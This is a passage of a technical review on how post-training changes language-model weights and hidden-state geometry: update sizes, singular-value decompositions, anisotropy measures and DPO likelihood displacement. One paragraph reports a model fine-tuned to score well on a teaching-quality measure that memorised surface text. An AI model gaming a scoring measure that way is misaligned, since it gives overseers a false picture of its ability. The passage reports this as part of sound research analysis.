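Zhu and colleagues also rotated attention matrices in two layers without changing the model's function, then trained the model again. In those layers, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotation also changes the size of each weight, so the rounding explanation predicts the same result. Comparing 32-bit weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

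### How large the updates are

The size of an update is a better way to compare training stages than the number of weights changed. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu measured the relative change of the attention and MLP matrices in 29 training stages. SFT changed them by 0.6 to 29%, while reinforcement learning or preference training after SFT changed them by 0.03 to 0.7%. Altaf likewise found that SFT accounted for almost all the difference between the base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B, with an update 9.8% of the size of the weights.

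Two models that Qi and colleagues list as trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model changed by about 8%, far more than the other reinforcement learning models. This is probably because the change was measured from the wrong starting model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues subtract the weights of Qwen3-14B, which is post-trained, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reverse happens, with the base model's weights subtracted although the listed starting model is the post-trained one. Both measurements would then consist mostly of the difference between a Qwen3 base model and its official post-trained version.

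Qi and colleagues use the 14-billion-parameter model to argue that SFT and reinforcement learning make nearly identical updates when data and compute match. They found a cosine of 0.98 between the rotation parts of the two updates, which had relative sizes of 0.084 for SFT and 0.0825 for reinforcement learning. Suppose both measured updates include the same gap between the Qwen3 models, the true reinforcement learning update is negligible, and the true SFT update is perpendicular to the gap. The cosine would then be 0.0825/0.084, or 0.98. The reported similarity therefore probably comes from the shared error.

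The rank of an update depends heavily on how it is measured. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates have 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. This is weak evidence that the updates use many directions, because scattered changes from rounding alone can give a matrix full rank. For the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeekMath 7B, the rank was 99.4% of the maximum, but Qi and colleagues found an average stable rank of only 18 for matrices with thousands of possible directions. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, some of which may be rounding noise.

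The measure also determines which part of a layer seems to change most. *Weight Patching* (2026) finds larger average changes in MLP matrices than in attention matrices in three Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an analysis of models specialised for medicine, finds the largest relative changes in attention matrices. In one of these medical models, the MLP matrices account for 87.8% of the total squared change, close to their 87.4% share of the parameters.

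### Rescaling, rotation and the null space

Qi and colleagues also asked what kind of change improves a model. They start from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix,

W = A Σ Bᵀ

where the columns of A and B are the left and right singular vectors and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. For an input along the vector bᵢ, the matrix produces an output along aᵢ, multiplied by σᵢ. They express the update ΔW in these coordinates as P = Aᵀ ΔW B and split it into three parts:

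rescaling = A diag(P) Bᵀ

rotation = A (P − diag(P)) Bᵀ

null-space part = ΔW − A P Bᵀ

Here diag(P) keeps only the diagonal of P. The rescaling part changes how strongly bᵢ produces aᵢ. The rotation part connects bᵢ to other output vectors. The null-space part uses input or output directions that the original matrix did not use. The three parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the update.

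For example, suppose a matrix has rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its update has rows (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0, 0.1). The matrix's singular vectors are the coordinate axes, so each part of the update is a separate set of entries. The 0.3 entry raises the first singular value from 3 to 3.3 and makes up 56% of the update's squared norm. The 0.1 entries in the first two columns are the rotation part (13%). The last column is the null-space part (31%), because the original matrix multiplies the third input coordinate by zero.

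In most of the training stages, rescaling made up about 1% or less of the squared update. Qi and colleagues removed it from each model and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. Of the 25 stages that had improved the average score by at least one point, the models from 24 stages stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's score. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell by 20.3 points, from 49.2 to 28.9, below its base model's 31.3. It often kept changing direction without giving a final answer, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per response, up from 46.

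In seven of the 25 stages, the whole improvement was smaller than 4.3 points, so staying within that margin is weak evidence. Other cases are more convincing. For example, SFT raised OLMo 3 7B's score from 7.3 to 61.1, and the model scored 62.0 without the rescaling part of the update. But that part made up only 0.3% of the squared update, and removing any other part of that size might have done as little harm.

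Qi and colleagues tested this in the two models with the largest rescaling shares by removing a random part of the same size instead.

| Model | Rescaling share of squared update | Points lost without rescaling | Points lost without a random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20% | 20.3 | 5.0 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 15% | 4.3 | 15.2 |

The two results support opposite conclusions. Most of the improvements on mathematics clearly remain without rescaling, but it is unclear whether rescaling matters less than other changes of the same size.

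Qi and colleagues note that the null-space share mostly reflects the shapes of the matrices. If a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, a random update has an expected null-space share of 1 − m/n. In OLMo 2 7B, the attention matrices are square and the MLP matrices are 4,096 by 11,008 or the reverse, so random updates would have an average share of 27% over the seven matrices in a layer. The measured shares were 26 to 27% for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

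### How much do unchanged singular values show?

Qi and colleagues also sorted the singular values of each matrix before and after training and computed the cosine between the two lists. The average cosine was above 0.9999 in all 29 stages. The measure is not very sensitive, so these high values are not strong evidence that post-training preserves something important.

The cosine similarity between two matrices' singular values cannot detect a common rescaling, since doubling every singular value leaves the cosine at 1. The largest values also dominate it. If a matrix has singular values of 100, 10, 5 and 1, doubling the smallest gives a cosine of 0.99995.

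For small updates, a high cosine is guaranteed. A standard result, which Zhu and colleagues also use, is

Σᵢ (σ′ᵢ − σᵢ)² ≤ ‖ΔW‖²

so if the relative size of an update is r, the cosine is at least √(1 − r²). This is above 0.9999 for any r below 0.014, and the overall update was smaller than that in 17 of the 29 stages.

The largest update, at 29% of the size of the weights, could have lowered the cosine to 0.957, but the measured value was 0.99993. Even so, this does not show that post-training specifically protects the singular values. To a first approximation,

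σ′ᵢ ≈ σᵢ + Pᵢᵢ

so the singular values respond only to the diagonal of P. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the diagonal has 0.02% of the entries, and a random update would put only about that share of its squared size there. Random updates should therefore also leave the larger singular values almost unchanged. Against this baseline, the rescaling shares of 15 and 20% in the two reasoning models are the surprising result.

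### Uniform scaling and matching rotations

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao propose a simpler description. They find that post-training multiplies nearly all singular values by about the same factor α and rotates the left and right singular vectors in the same way:

W′ ≈ (A Q)(α Σ)(B Q)ᵀ

where Q is a rotation. In models trained on long chains of reasoning, the scaling factors were higher for the attention output matrices than for the others. He and Cao compare the scaling to a temperature setting, since it can make the model's attention and its final probabilities more or less concentrated.

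The researchers tested the uniform scaling by replacing the singular values of post-trained models with scaled values from the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 85.1 to 85.6% on GSM8K but fell from 65.5 to 61.7% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 62.9 to 69.5%. When the singular values came from a separately trained base model, both models scored zero.

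DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is also the model that lost 20.3 points when Qi and colleagues removed the scaling. He and Cao kept a common scaling factor and discarded only the finer changes. Together, the results suggest that this model needs the overall scale but not the exact singular values. The comparison is imperfect, because the benchmarks differed and He and Cao limited answers to 1,024 tokens.

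The matching rotations are less informative, because any small update produces them. If the new matrix is close to the old one, then A′ Σ′ B′ᵀ ≈ A Σ Bᵀ. Write Q₁ = AᵀA′ for the rotation of the left vectors and Q₂ = BᵀB′ for that of the right vectors. It follows that

Q₁ Σ′ ≈ Σ Q₂  and  Q₂ Σ′ ≈ Σ Q₁

Under these equations, entries of Q₁ and Q₂ can be large only where an old and a new singular value are nearly equal, and there the corresponding entries of the two matrices must be nearly equal too. Random noise would have the same effect. He and Cao compared post-trained models with a separately pretrained model, which does not rule this out.

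They also combined the new left vectors with the old right vectors in the attention matrices, and accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the left vectors' rotation to the right vectors too, accuracy on GSM8K returned to 84.5%. They conclude that the rotations encode what the model learned in post-training. But the order and signs of singular vectors can differ between two decompositions, so combining vectors from both can scramble a matrix that has hardly changed. The experiment shows that left and right vectors have to match, which would be true without post-training.

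### Comparing the layers with the vocabulary matrices

*GRRR* covers only the seven attention and MLP matrices in each layer and tests the resulting models only on mathematics. It therefore cannot show whether the vocabulary matrices change less than those matrices, or whether changes to the vocabulary matrices matter for chat or refusals.

Wu, Li and colleagues made the closest comparison, plotting the share of changed weights in each part of several 7-billion-parameter models. After reinforcement learning, most changes were in the layers, with few in either vocabulary matrix. After SFT, the embedding matrix had hardly changed, but the unembedding matrix had changed significantly. The SFT result fits what we would expect from the gradients in untied models, where each position contributes to the gradient of every unembedding row.

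However, this is again a count of changed weights, and the count depends on how large the weights are. In OLMo 2 1B, a typical embedding entry reached about 0.15 during pretraining. Adjacent bf16 numbers are eight times as far apart near 0.15 as near 0.02, so rounding would hide many more updates of the same size.

The relative sizes of the changes support a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. In the 14-billion-parameter model from *What Broke & Why*, both vocabulary matrices changed less than half as much as the MLP matrices. Results for SFT and full instruct models are less consistent. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which ties its vocabulary matrices, nearly all entries changed in both the shared matrix and the layers. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that all 291 stored tensors of Llama 3.1 8B, including both vocabulary matrices, differ between the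 base and instruct versions.

Narrow fine-tuning can even change the unembedding matrix far more than the layers. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a 64-layer model fine-tuned with low-rank adapters to score well on a measure of teaching quality. The update to its unembedding matrix was 18 to 30 times as large per entry as the update to any layer. The model had memorised surface text, which it could do largely by changing its output scores. Training that preserved more varied answers put more of the change into the layers, but in most cases 66 to 80% of the change was still in the unembedding matrix.

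A better comparison would use a model family with public checkpoints after each stage, such as OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, and measure every matrix in the same way, preferably from 32-bit weights. For the unembedding matrix, it would subtract the average change across rows, because that average does not affect the output probabilities of an untied model. Each result would also need a random update of the same size as a baseline. For example, under the decomposition from *GRRR*, a random update to Llama 3's unembedding matrix, which has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, would have a null-space share of 97%.

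One could find out which changes matter by restoring the base model's weights in one part of the network at a time and then testing the model on conversation, refusals and mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues restored the vocabulary matrices of two early chat models and saw no loss on MT-Bench, but they did not restore the layers in between for comparison.

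## Does post-training make a model's representations more or less anisotropic?

Post-training can make a model's representations more or less anisotropic, depending on the training method. Li and colleagues followed one chat model, Tülu 3.1, through every stage of its post-training. Its hidden states spread over more directions during SFT and DPO and over fewer during reinforcement learning. Older studies of fine-tuning disagree about the direction of change, largely because they measured different vectors in different ways.

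These results are about hidden states, and the weights may not show the same changes. A pretrained weight matrix typically has a stable rank between 109 and 184. In *GRRR*, even an SFT update with a stable rank of 382 changed the matrix's stable rank by only about 1.3%. But small weight changes in many layers can add up to a visible change in the hidden states.

### Why pretrained models are anisotropic

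One cause of anisotropy is the uneven frequency of tokens, since training pushes the output vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction. Gao and colleagues described this in 2019 and attributed much of it to tied embedding and unembedding matrices, as Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) recount in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*. But the effect does not require tying, and tying may even reduce it. In the largest models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the average cosine between unembedding rows was 0.56 with tied matrices and 0.66 with untied ones.

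In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings through the later part of pretraining and found another effect of frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from that position. In two EuroBERT models, whose developers balanced the training data across languages, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

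A second cause is that a hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Li and colleagues studied this in a toy model, a linear network with a softmax output. Gradient descent first separated the common classes, and the effective rank rose. The rare classes then had to share directions that were already in use, the strongest direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell. This fall did not occur when all classes were equally common or when there were about as many dimensions as classes.

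Real models go through similar phases. In the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, RankMe dropped early in pretraining, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. How anisotropic a base model is therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped pretraining.

Self-attention may also cause anisotropy. According to Bernas and colleagues, Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that it does so by itself, whatever the training objective. Post-training removes none of these causes, because it keeps the architecture and vocabulary, and its data also has uneven token frequencies.

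### Fine-tuning in the BERT era

Before chat models, developers usually took an encoder such as BERT, which pretraining had taught to fill in masked words, and fine-tuned it for a single task. Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured isotropy, the opposite of anisotropy, with

I = min F(u) / max F(u),  where F(u) = Σᵢ exp(u · wᵢ)

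Here the wᵢ are the hidden states of words, and u runs over the main directions of the set. A value of 1 means a perfectly even spread. The table also gives the isotropy after subtracting the average vector.

| Model | Correlation with human ratings (×100) | Isotropy | Isotropy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 0.000011 | 0.00011 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 0.0041 | 0.0066 |
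| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 0.0000025 | 0.083 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 0.00033 | 0.0061 |

Fine-tuning raised isotropy in both models, but it stayed close to zero, so Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that it cannot explain the large gain in performance. When the representations were centred before measuring, RoBERTa's isotropy instead fell to less than a tenth of its value before fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning made RoBERTa more or less isotropic therefore depends on centring.

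The measure also depends on the length of the vectors. It is 0.53 for the four vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and halving every vector raises it to 0.84 without changing the shape of the set. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained their models on cosines, which ignore length, so the lengths could have changed freely, which may account for some of the differences in the table.

The clearer finding is that fine-tuning put most of what the task needed into a few dozen directions. Removing the 12 strongest directions, after centring, raised pretrained BERT's score from 54.1 to 69.2 but lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 84.4 to 82.1. Removing the 700 weakest of its 768 directions lowered the fine-tuned model's score by only 1.5 points. The fine-tuned vectors were also less isotropic than the pretrained ones after the top 12 directions were removed from both, which suggests that fine-tuning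 had stretched other directions too.

Fine-tuning on other tasks made the vectors more anisotropic. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to recognise what a user wants. Isotropy, computed with the same formula on centred vectors for whole utterances, fell from about 0.96 to 0.71. Their value for pretrained BERT is thousands of times the one in the table above, so absolute values from different studies are not comparable.

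Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the longest*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two yes-or-no tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Anisotropy rose during training, and by the end a single direction accounted for 66 to 83% of the variance. They attribute part of the rise to a direction that separates the two classes.

### Why classifiers may not predict chat models

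A classifier needs only one direction to separate two classes, and separating them well makes the set of vectors anisotropic almost by definition. Suppose the vectors of two equally common classes have averages at +m and −m along a line, and the vectors in each class have a total variance of s² around their average. The line then accounts for at least m² / (m² + s²) of the variance, which is 80% when m is twice s.

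A chat model still has to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so it cannot discard most of its directions as fine-tuned BERT can. Li and colleagues tested this on base models with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo 2 7B answered 97% of the questions correctly, both with all its directions and without the 50 strongest. With only those 50, it got 31%, where guessing would get 25%. Fine-tuned BERT, by contrast, did nearly as well with only its 68 strongest directions as with all of them. The comparison is rough because 50 directions are a much smaller share of OLMo's hidden state than 68 are of BERT's.

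### RankMe during SFT and DPO

Tülu 3.1 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Li and colleagues measured RankMe on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. The settings they list use 15,000 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 512 tokens long. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They give these results only as curves, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare with those in other models.

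Li and colleagues suggest that SFT spreads out the hidden states because the model memorises particular instructions and answers. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining on two chat datasets. Later checkpoints had a higher RankMe and fitted the dataset they were fine-tuned on better, but did no better, or slightly worse, on the other. When another language model judged pairs of answers, the models fine-tuned on one dataset beat those fine-tuned on the other in 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for later ones, so the choice of data seems to matter more after longer pretraining. But longer pretraining changes many things besides RankMe, so the experiment does not show that memorisation caused the rise in RankMe in Tülu 3.1.

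For DPO, they offer an explanation based on the form of the loss. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the two scaled log ratios in the DPO loss, the first for the preferred response and the second for the rejected one. The loss is then

−log sigmoid(r⁺ − r⁻) = −log( exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) )

This has the form of a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for telling a positive example from negative ones (here, only one). In vision models, contrastive training is known to raise the effective rank as the network learns more features that separate the examples.

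The analogy between DPO and contrastive vision training is imperfect because they compare different things. Contrastive vision training compares representations, so lowering the loss pushes the vectors of different images apart. DPO compares the probabilities of two responses, which a model can change without spreading out its hidden states. The ordinary SFT loss is also contrastive, with every other token in the vocabulary as a negative, so having a contrastive loss does not distinguish DPO from SFT.

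Altaf ran DPO on a small model twice, once with real preferences and once with half the labels swapped at random so that they carried no information about which answer was better. The two weight updates had nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055 as fractions of the maximum. Altaf did not measure hidden states, but the same control could help test why RankMe rises. If it rose equally in both runs, learning to separate good answers from bad ones could not explain the rise.

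### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Li and colleagues connect the fall in RankMe during RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They measured variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. With N samples per problem, of which c are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the N samples are all wrong. The final score is the average over all problems, and Li and colleagues used N = 512.

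A model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other.

| | Correct out of 512, problem A | Correct out of 512, problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 5 | 2.1% | 27.5% | 98.5% |
| After training | 256 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Tülu 3.1 showed this kind of reversal on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, it beat the DPO model it started from at pass@16, but at pass@256 both the DPO model and an intermediate checkpoint did better. After reinforcement learning, the model was more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but solved fewer of the problems that need many attempts.

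This does not show that the lower RankMe caused the loss of variety. RankMe describes how hidden states vary across texts, whereas pass@256 depends on how much the answers to a single problem vary, so a model could represent different texts in fewer directions and still answer each question in many ways. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", and the post-training results come from one chain of training stages.

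### Channels with large average values

A few coordinates of the hidden state, called channels, often have values far from zero on nearly every token. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, studied these channels in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each layer, they averaged every channel over many tokens and took the absolute value vₖ of each average. A channel counts as an outlier if

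vₖ > m + 6s

where m is the median of these values and s is the median distance from m. If the channel averages followed a normal distribution, about 0.2% of channels would pass. In fact 4 to 5% did, or about 64 of 1,536 channels per layer, so the outliers are not just the tail of a bell curve. The cut-off of 6 is still arbitrary, and the averages came from 256 mathematics prompts, so other text might give a somewhat different set.

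Jha and colleagues then set these channels to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that guesses evenly among N tokens has a perplexity of N. They repeated the measurement with an equal number of other, randomly chosen channels set to zero instead. For the last column, they rescaled each hidden state to its original length after zeroing the channels.

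| Channels removed | Pretrained model | After SFT on mathematics | After SFT, length restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 10.4 | |
| Outliers | 3.9 million | 2.4 million | 2.0 million |
| Same number of others | 31 | 38 | 35 |

The outlier channels are essential to the model, but setting them to zero does not show what they do. Giving equal probability to each of the model's roughly 152,000 tokens would produce a perplexity of 152,000, so a perplexity of 2 million means that the model confidently predicts wrong tokens. This can happen when later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Setting each channel to its average value instead would remove only the information that varies between tokens.

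### Do SFT and reinforcement learning change different channels?

Jha and colleagues trained two copies of the pretrained model, one with SFT and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The set of outlier channels changed more under SFT than under GRPO. In another run, they applied GRPO after SFT, and the other channels changed by a larger percentage than the outliers did. They conclude that the outliers, which they call coherence channels, keep the model's language coherent while the others, which they call reasoning channels, adapt to reasoning.

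Both results may have a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights much less than SFT, and a smaller change moves fewer channels across a fixed threshold. Using percentages also favours the conclusion, because the outliers start out so large. If the outlier channels have a combined size of 100 and the others 10, a change of 2 in each group is a 2% change for the outliers and a 20% change for the others.

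Jha and colleagues also compared the subspaces that hidden states occupy in correct and incorrect solutions. They overlapped almost completely in the outlier channels and less in the others. But subspaces overlap more by chance when there are fewer channels. By the paper's formula, two random 32-dimensional subspaces would typically overlap by about 0.71 within the 64 outlier channels and 0.15 within the other 1,472.

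Jha and colleagues' training method, which freezes the model and learns only a multiplier for each channel, provides better evidence. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 64.5 to 70.0%. Training only the outlier channels' multipliers gave 65.1%, compared with 67.5% for a matched set of other channels and 69.4% for all the non-outlier channels. Rescaling the outliers therefore helps little with mathematics, at least with this method. This does not show that the outliers are responsible for coherence, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity does not measure coherence directly. They ran the diagnostic experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, which is quite different from a general assistant.

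*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports the broader contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. It fits a shared set of features to the hidden states of models before and after training. SFT erased some features and created many that were almost unique to the trained model, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. This too may mostly reflect how far each method moves the model.

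### Why the results differ

The studies used different vectors, text and measures, and only some of them subtracted the average vector first.

| Study | Vectors and text | Measure | Average subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaee and Pilehvar | Words in sentence pairs | Isotropy ratio | Both ways | More isotropic; RoBERTa less so after centring |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole user requests | Isotropy ratio | Yes | Less isotropic |
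| Kudrjashov and colleagues | Whole inputs to a classifier | Share of the top direction | Both ways | Less isotropic |
| Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer, probably web text | RankMe | Yes | More isotropic in SFT and DPO, less in RLVR |
| Jha and colleagues | All tokens, many layers, mathematics | Channels with outlying averages | No | SFT changes the set more than GRPO |

The last two rows are compatible because they describe different parts of the hidden states. Jha and colleagues select channels by their average values, while Li and colleagues subtract those averages before computing RankMe. The two parts can change in opposite directions. Suppose training turns the four vectors (4, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is (1, 0), into (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), whose average is (4, 0). The mean pairwise cosine rises from −0.17 to 0.96, which looks like a collapse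 into a narrow cone, but RankMe also rises, from 1.38 to 2, which looks like an expansion. SFT could likewise raise RankMe while lengthening the average hidden-state vector.

The choice of text could matter just as much. Passages of web text end in many different tokens, but prompts in a chat template usually end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The hidden states at that marker are more alike than those at the ends of web passages, and post-training shapes them directly. RankMe might therefore change differently on chat prompts than on web text. Someone could check this by measuring RankMe and the length of the average vector on both kinds of text, at each training stage of a model with public checkpoints, such as OLMo 2.

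Lazić and colleagues found concentration in Gemma 3's unembedding matrix after instruction tuning. This finding is also consistent with the rise in RankMe, which measures representations rather than weights.

### Does anisotropy predict quality?

Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect, because it makes unrelated words look similar and may limit what a model can express. Bernas and colleagues describe a more recent view that it can be harmless or even useful, partly because vectors that form clusters cannot also be spread evenly.

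Kulkarni and colleagues tested the link between effective rank and prediction loss in their 108 small models. The table gives the rank correlations. A negative value means that models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

| Effective rank of | Simple correlation with loss | Correlation after controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
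| Final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 |

The two simple correlations are strong but have opposite signs, and both nearly vanish after controlling for model size, batch size and other settings. These settings affect both the geometry and the loss, which alone can produce a correlation. Results from individual models are consistent with this. Pythia-14M's predictions got worse late in pretraining, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained a similar model with a small batch size, the effective rank became very low without the loss getting worse.

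The effective rank of the hidden states predicted somewhat better how well a model could be fine-tuned. After fine-tuning on mathematical web pages, effective rank still had a correlation of −0.31 with the loss when controlling for training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues do not consider this correlation reliable across datasets.

Within a single pretraining run, a higher effective rank can accompany worse performance. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints of six Pythia and OLMo 2 models and found that RankMe correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy (−0.62 to −0.89). RankMe falls in the later part of pretraining while accuracy keeps improving, so training time alone could explain the correlations. Either way, we can't infer from RankMe alone that Tülu 3.1 improved during SFT and DPO, when its RankMe rose, or was damaged during RLVR, when it fell.

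*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a higher effective rank helps. It adds a second objective to pretraining, which trains the final hidden state to predict an early layer's representation of the next token. This kept the effective rank higher than in ordinary pretraining and improved benchmark scores in models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The largest model gained 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the objective also gives the model a richer training signal at every position, and that alone could explain the gains. Training with an objective that raises the effective rank without adding any information about the next token would separate the two effects.

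## How does unembedding geometry shape the effect of preference training?

Preference training can change a model's output while hardly changing its unembedding matrix. When training moves the hidden state, the arrangement of the matrix's rows determines which tokens gain probability, and sometimes the preferred response does not become more likely.

### The DPO gradient where two responses first differ

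The DPO loss introduced earlier depends only on the margin m between the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻:

L = −ln sigmoid(βm),  m = ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻) − c

where c is the same difference under the reference model. The derivative of L with respect to m is −g, where g = β(1 − sigmoid(βm)). Training starts at m = 0, where g is β/2, and g shrinks as m grows.

Suppose the responses first differ at a position where the preferred one has token a and the rejected one has token b. The text up to that point is the same, so both share one hidden state h, and the position contributes

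ln pₐ − ln p_b = ℓₐ − ℓ_b = (uₐ − u_b) · h

to the margin. The sum in the softmax denominator cancels, and with it every other token in the vocabulary. The gradients are

∂L/∂uₐ = −g h,  ∂L/∂u_b = g h,  ∂L/∂h = −g (uₐ − u_b)

Gradient descent moves the preferred token's row of the unembedding matrix towards the hidden state h and the rejected token's row away from it. The other rows get no gradient. The hidden state moves along the difference between the two tokens' rows.

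After that position the two texts differ, so their hidden states also differ and their gradients do not cancel. Tokens in the preferred response contribute the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by g, tokens in the rejected response contribute theirs multiplied by −g, and every row of the unembedding matrix receives a gradient.

### How the preferred token can lose

For example, a three-token vocabulary could have the unembedding rows (2, 1) for the preferred token, (2, 0) for the rejected token and (0, 3) for a third token. The preferred row minus the rejected row is (0, 1), so training raises the second coordinate of the hidden state. In the table, the unembedding rows stay fixed, β = 0.1, and the first line is the reference model.

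| Hidden state | Preferred | Rejected | Third token | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% | 0.693 |
| (2, 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.644 |
| (2, 2) | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% | 0.598 |
| (2, 3) | 11.8% | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.554 |

The loss falls throughout because the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' logits keeps growing. But for each unit the hidden state moves, the preferred token's logit rises by 1 and the third token's by 3. In general, token i's logit changes in proportion to uᵢ · (uₐ − u_b), so the token whose unembedding row extends furthest in the direction of uₐ − u_b gains the most, even if it appears in neither response.

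Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training likelihood displacement. For one-token responses, their proof gives the rate of change of ln pₐ as

g [ (uₐ − ū) · (uₐ − u_b) + (1 − pₐ + p_b) ‖h‖² ]

where ū is the average of all rows, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. The part with ū comes from moving the hidden state and can be negative. In the example it is 0.48 at (2, 0) and −0.87 at (2, 2). The part with ‖h‖² comes from moving the rows and is never negative. If a developer trained only the unembedding matrix, the preferred token could not lose probability here.

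The formula treats the hidden state as a free parameter with the same learning rate as the rows. Taken literally, it would rarely predict displacement in a large model, where ‖h‖² is typically in the thousands and the rows are short. But in a real network, every layer helps determine the hidden state, so it can move much further than the formula allows.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case, using DPO on a single prompt to make a model prefer one single-token answer to another. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

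| Model | Training preference | Preferred token's fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (with a space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Training can hardly have changed the rows of the unembedding matrix. It lasted 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, with an optimiser that scales its steps much as Adam does. An entry of the matrix would change by about 0.00002, enough to change a logit by roughly 0.1. For the probability of "Yes" to fall from 0.99 to 0.03, its logit has to drop by about 8 relative to the alternatives. Nearly all of the effect must therefore have come from changes in the hidden state.

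Some of these falls were temporary. Razin and colleagues also list the tokens whose probability had risen most after 5, 25 and 100 steps. Words with the opposite meaning appear only in the lists for step 5. By step 25, nearly all the gain had gone to the preferred token or another spelling of it, and in Gemma-2B the probability of "No" ended 0.84 above where it started. The experiment shows that training can briefly favour an opposite answer, but not that it usually still does so by the end.

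### Similar responses and refusals

For longer responses, the effect also depends on how similar the hidden states of the two responses are. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each response, giving s⁺ and s⁻, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖²

If s⁺ = (3, 1), a rejected response with s⁻ = (4, 1) scores 3, and one with s⁻ = (1, 3) scores −4. A higher score should mean more displacement. The score simplifies an exact formula by setting all its coefficients to one, although only about 69% are positive in practice.

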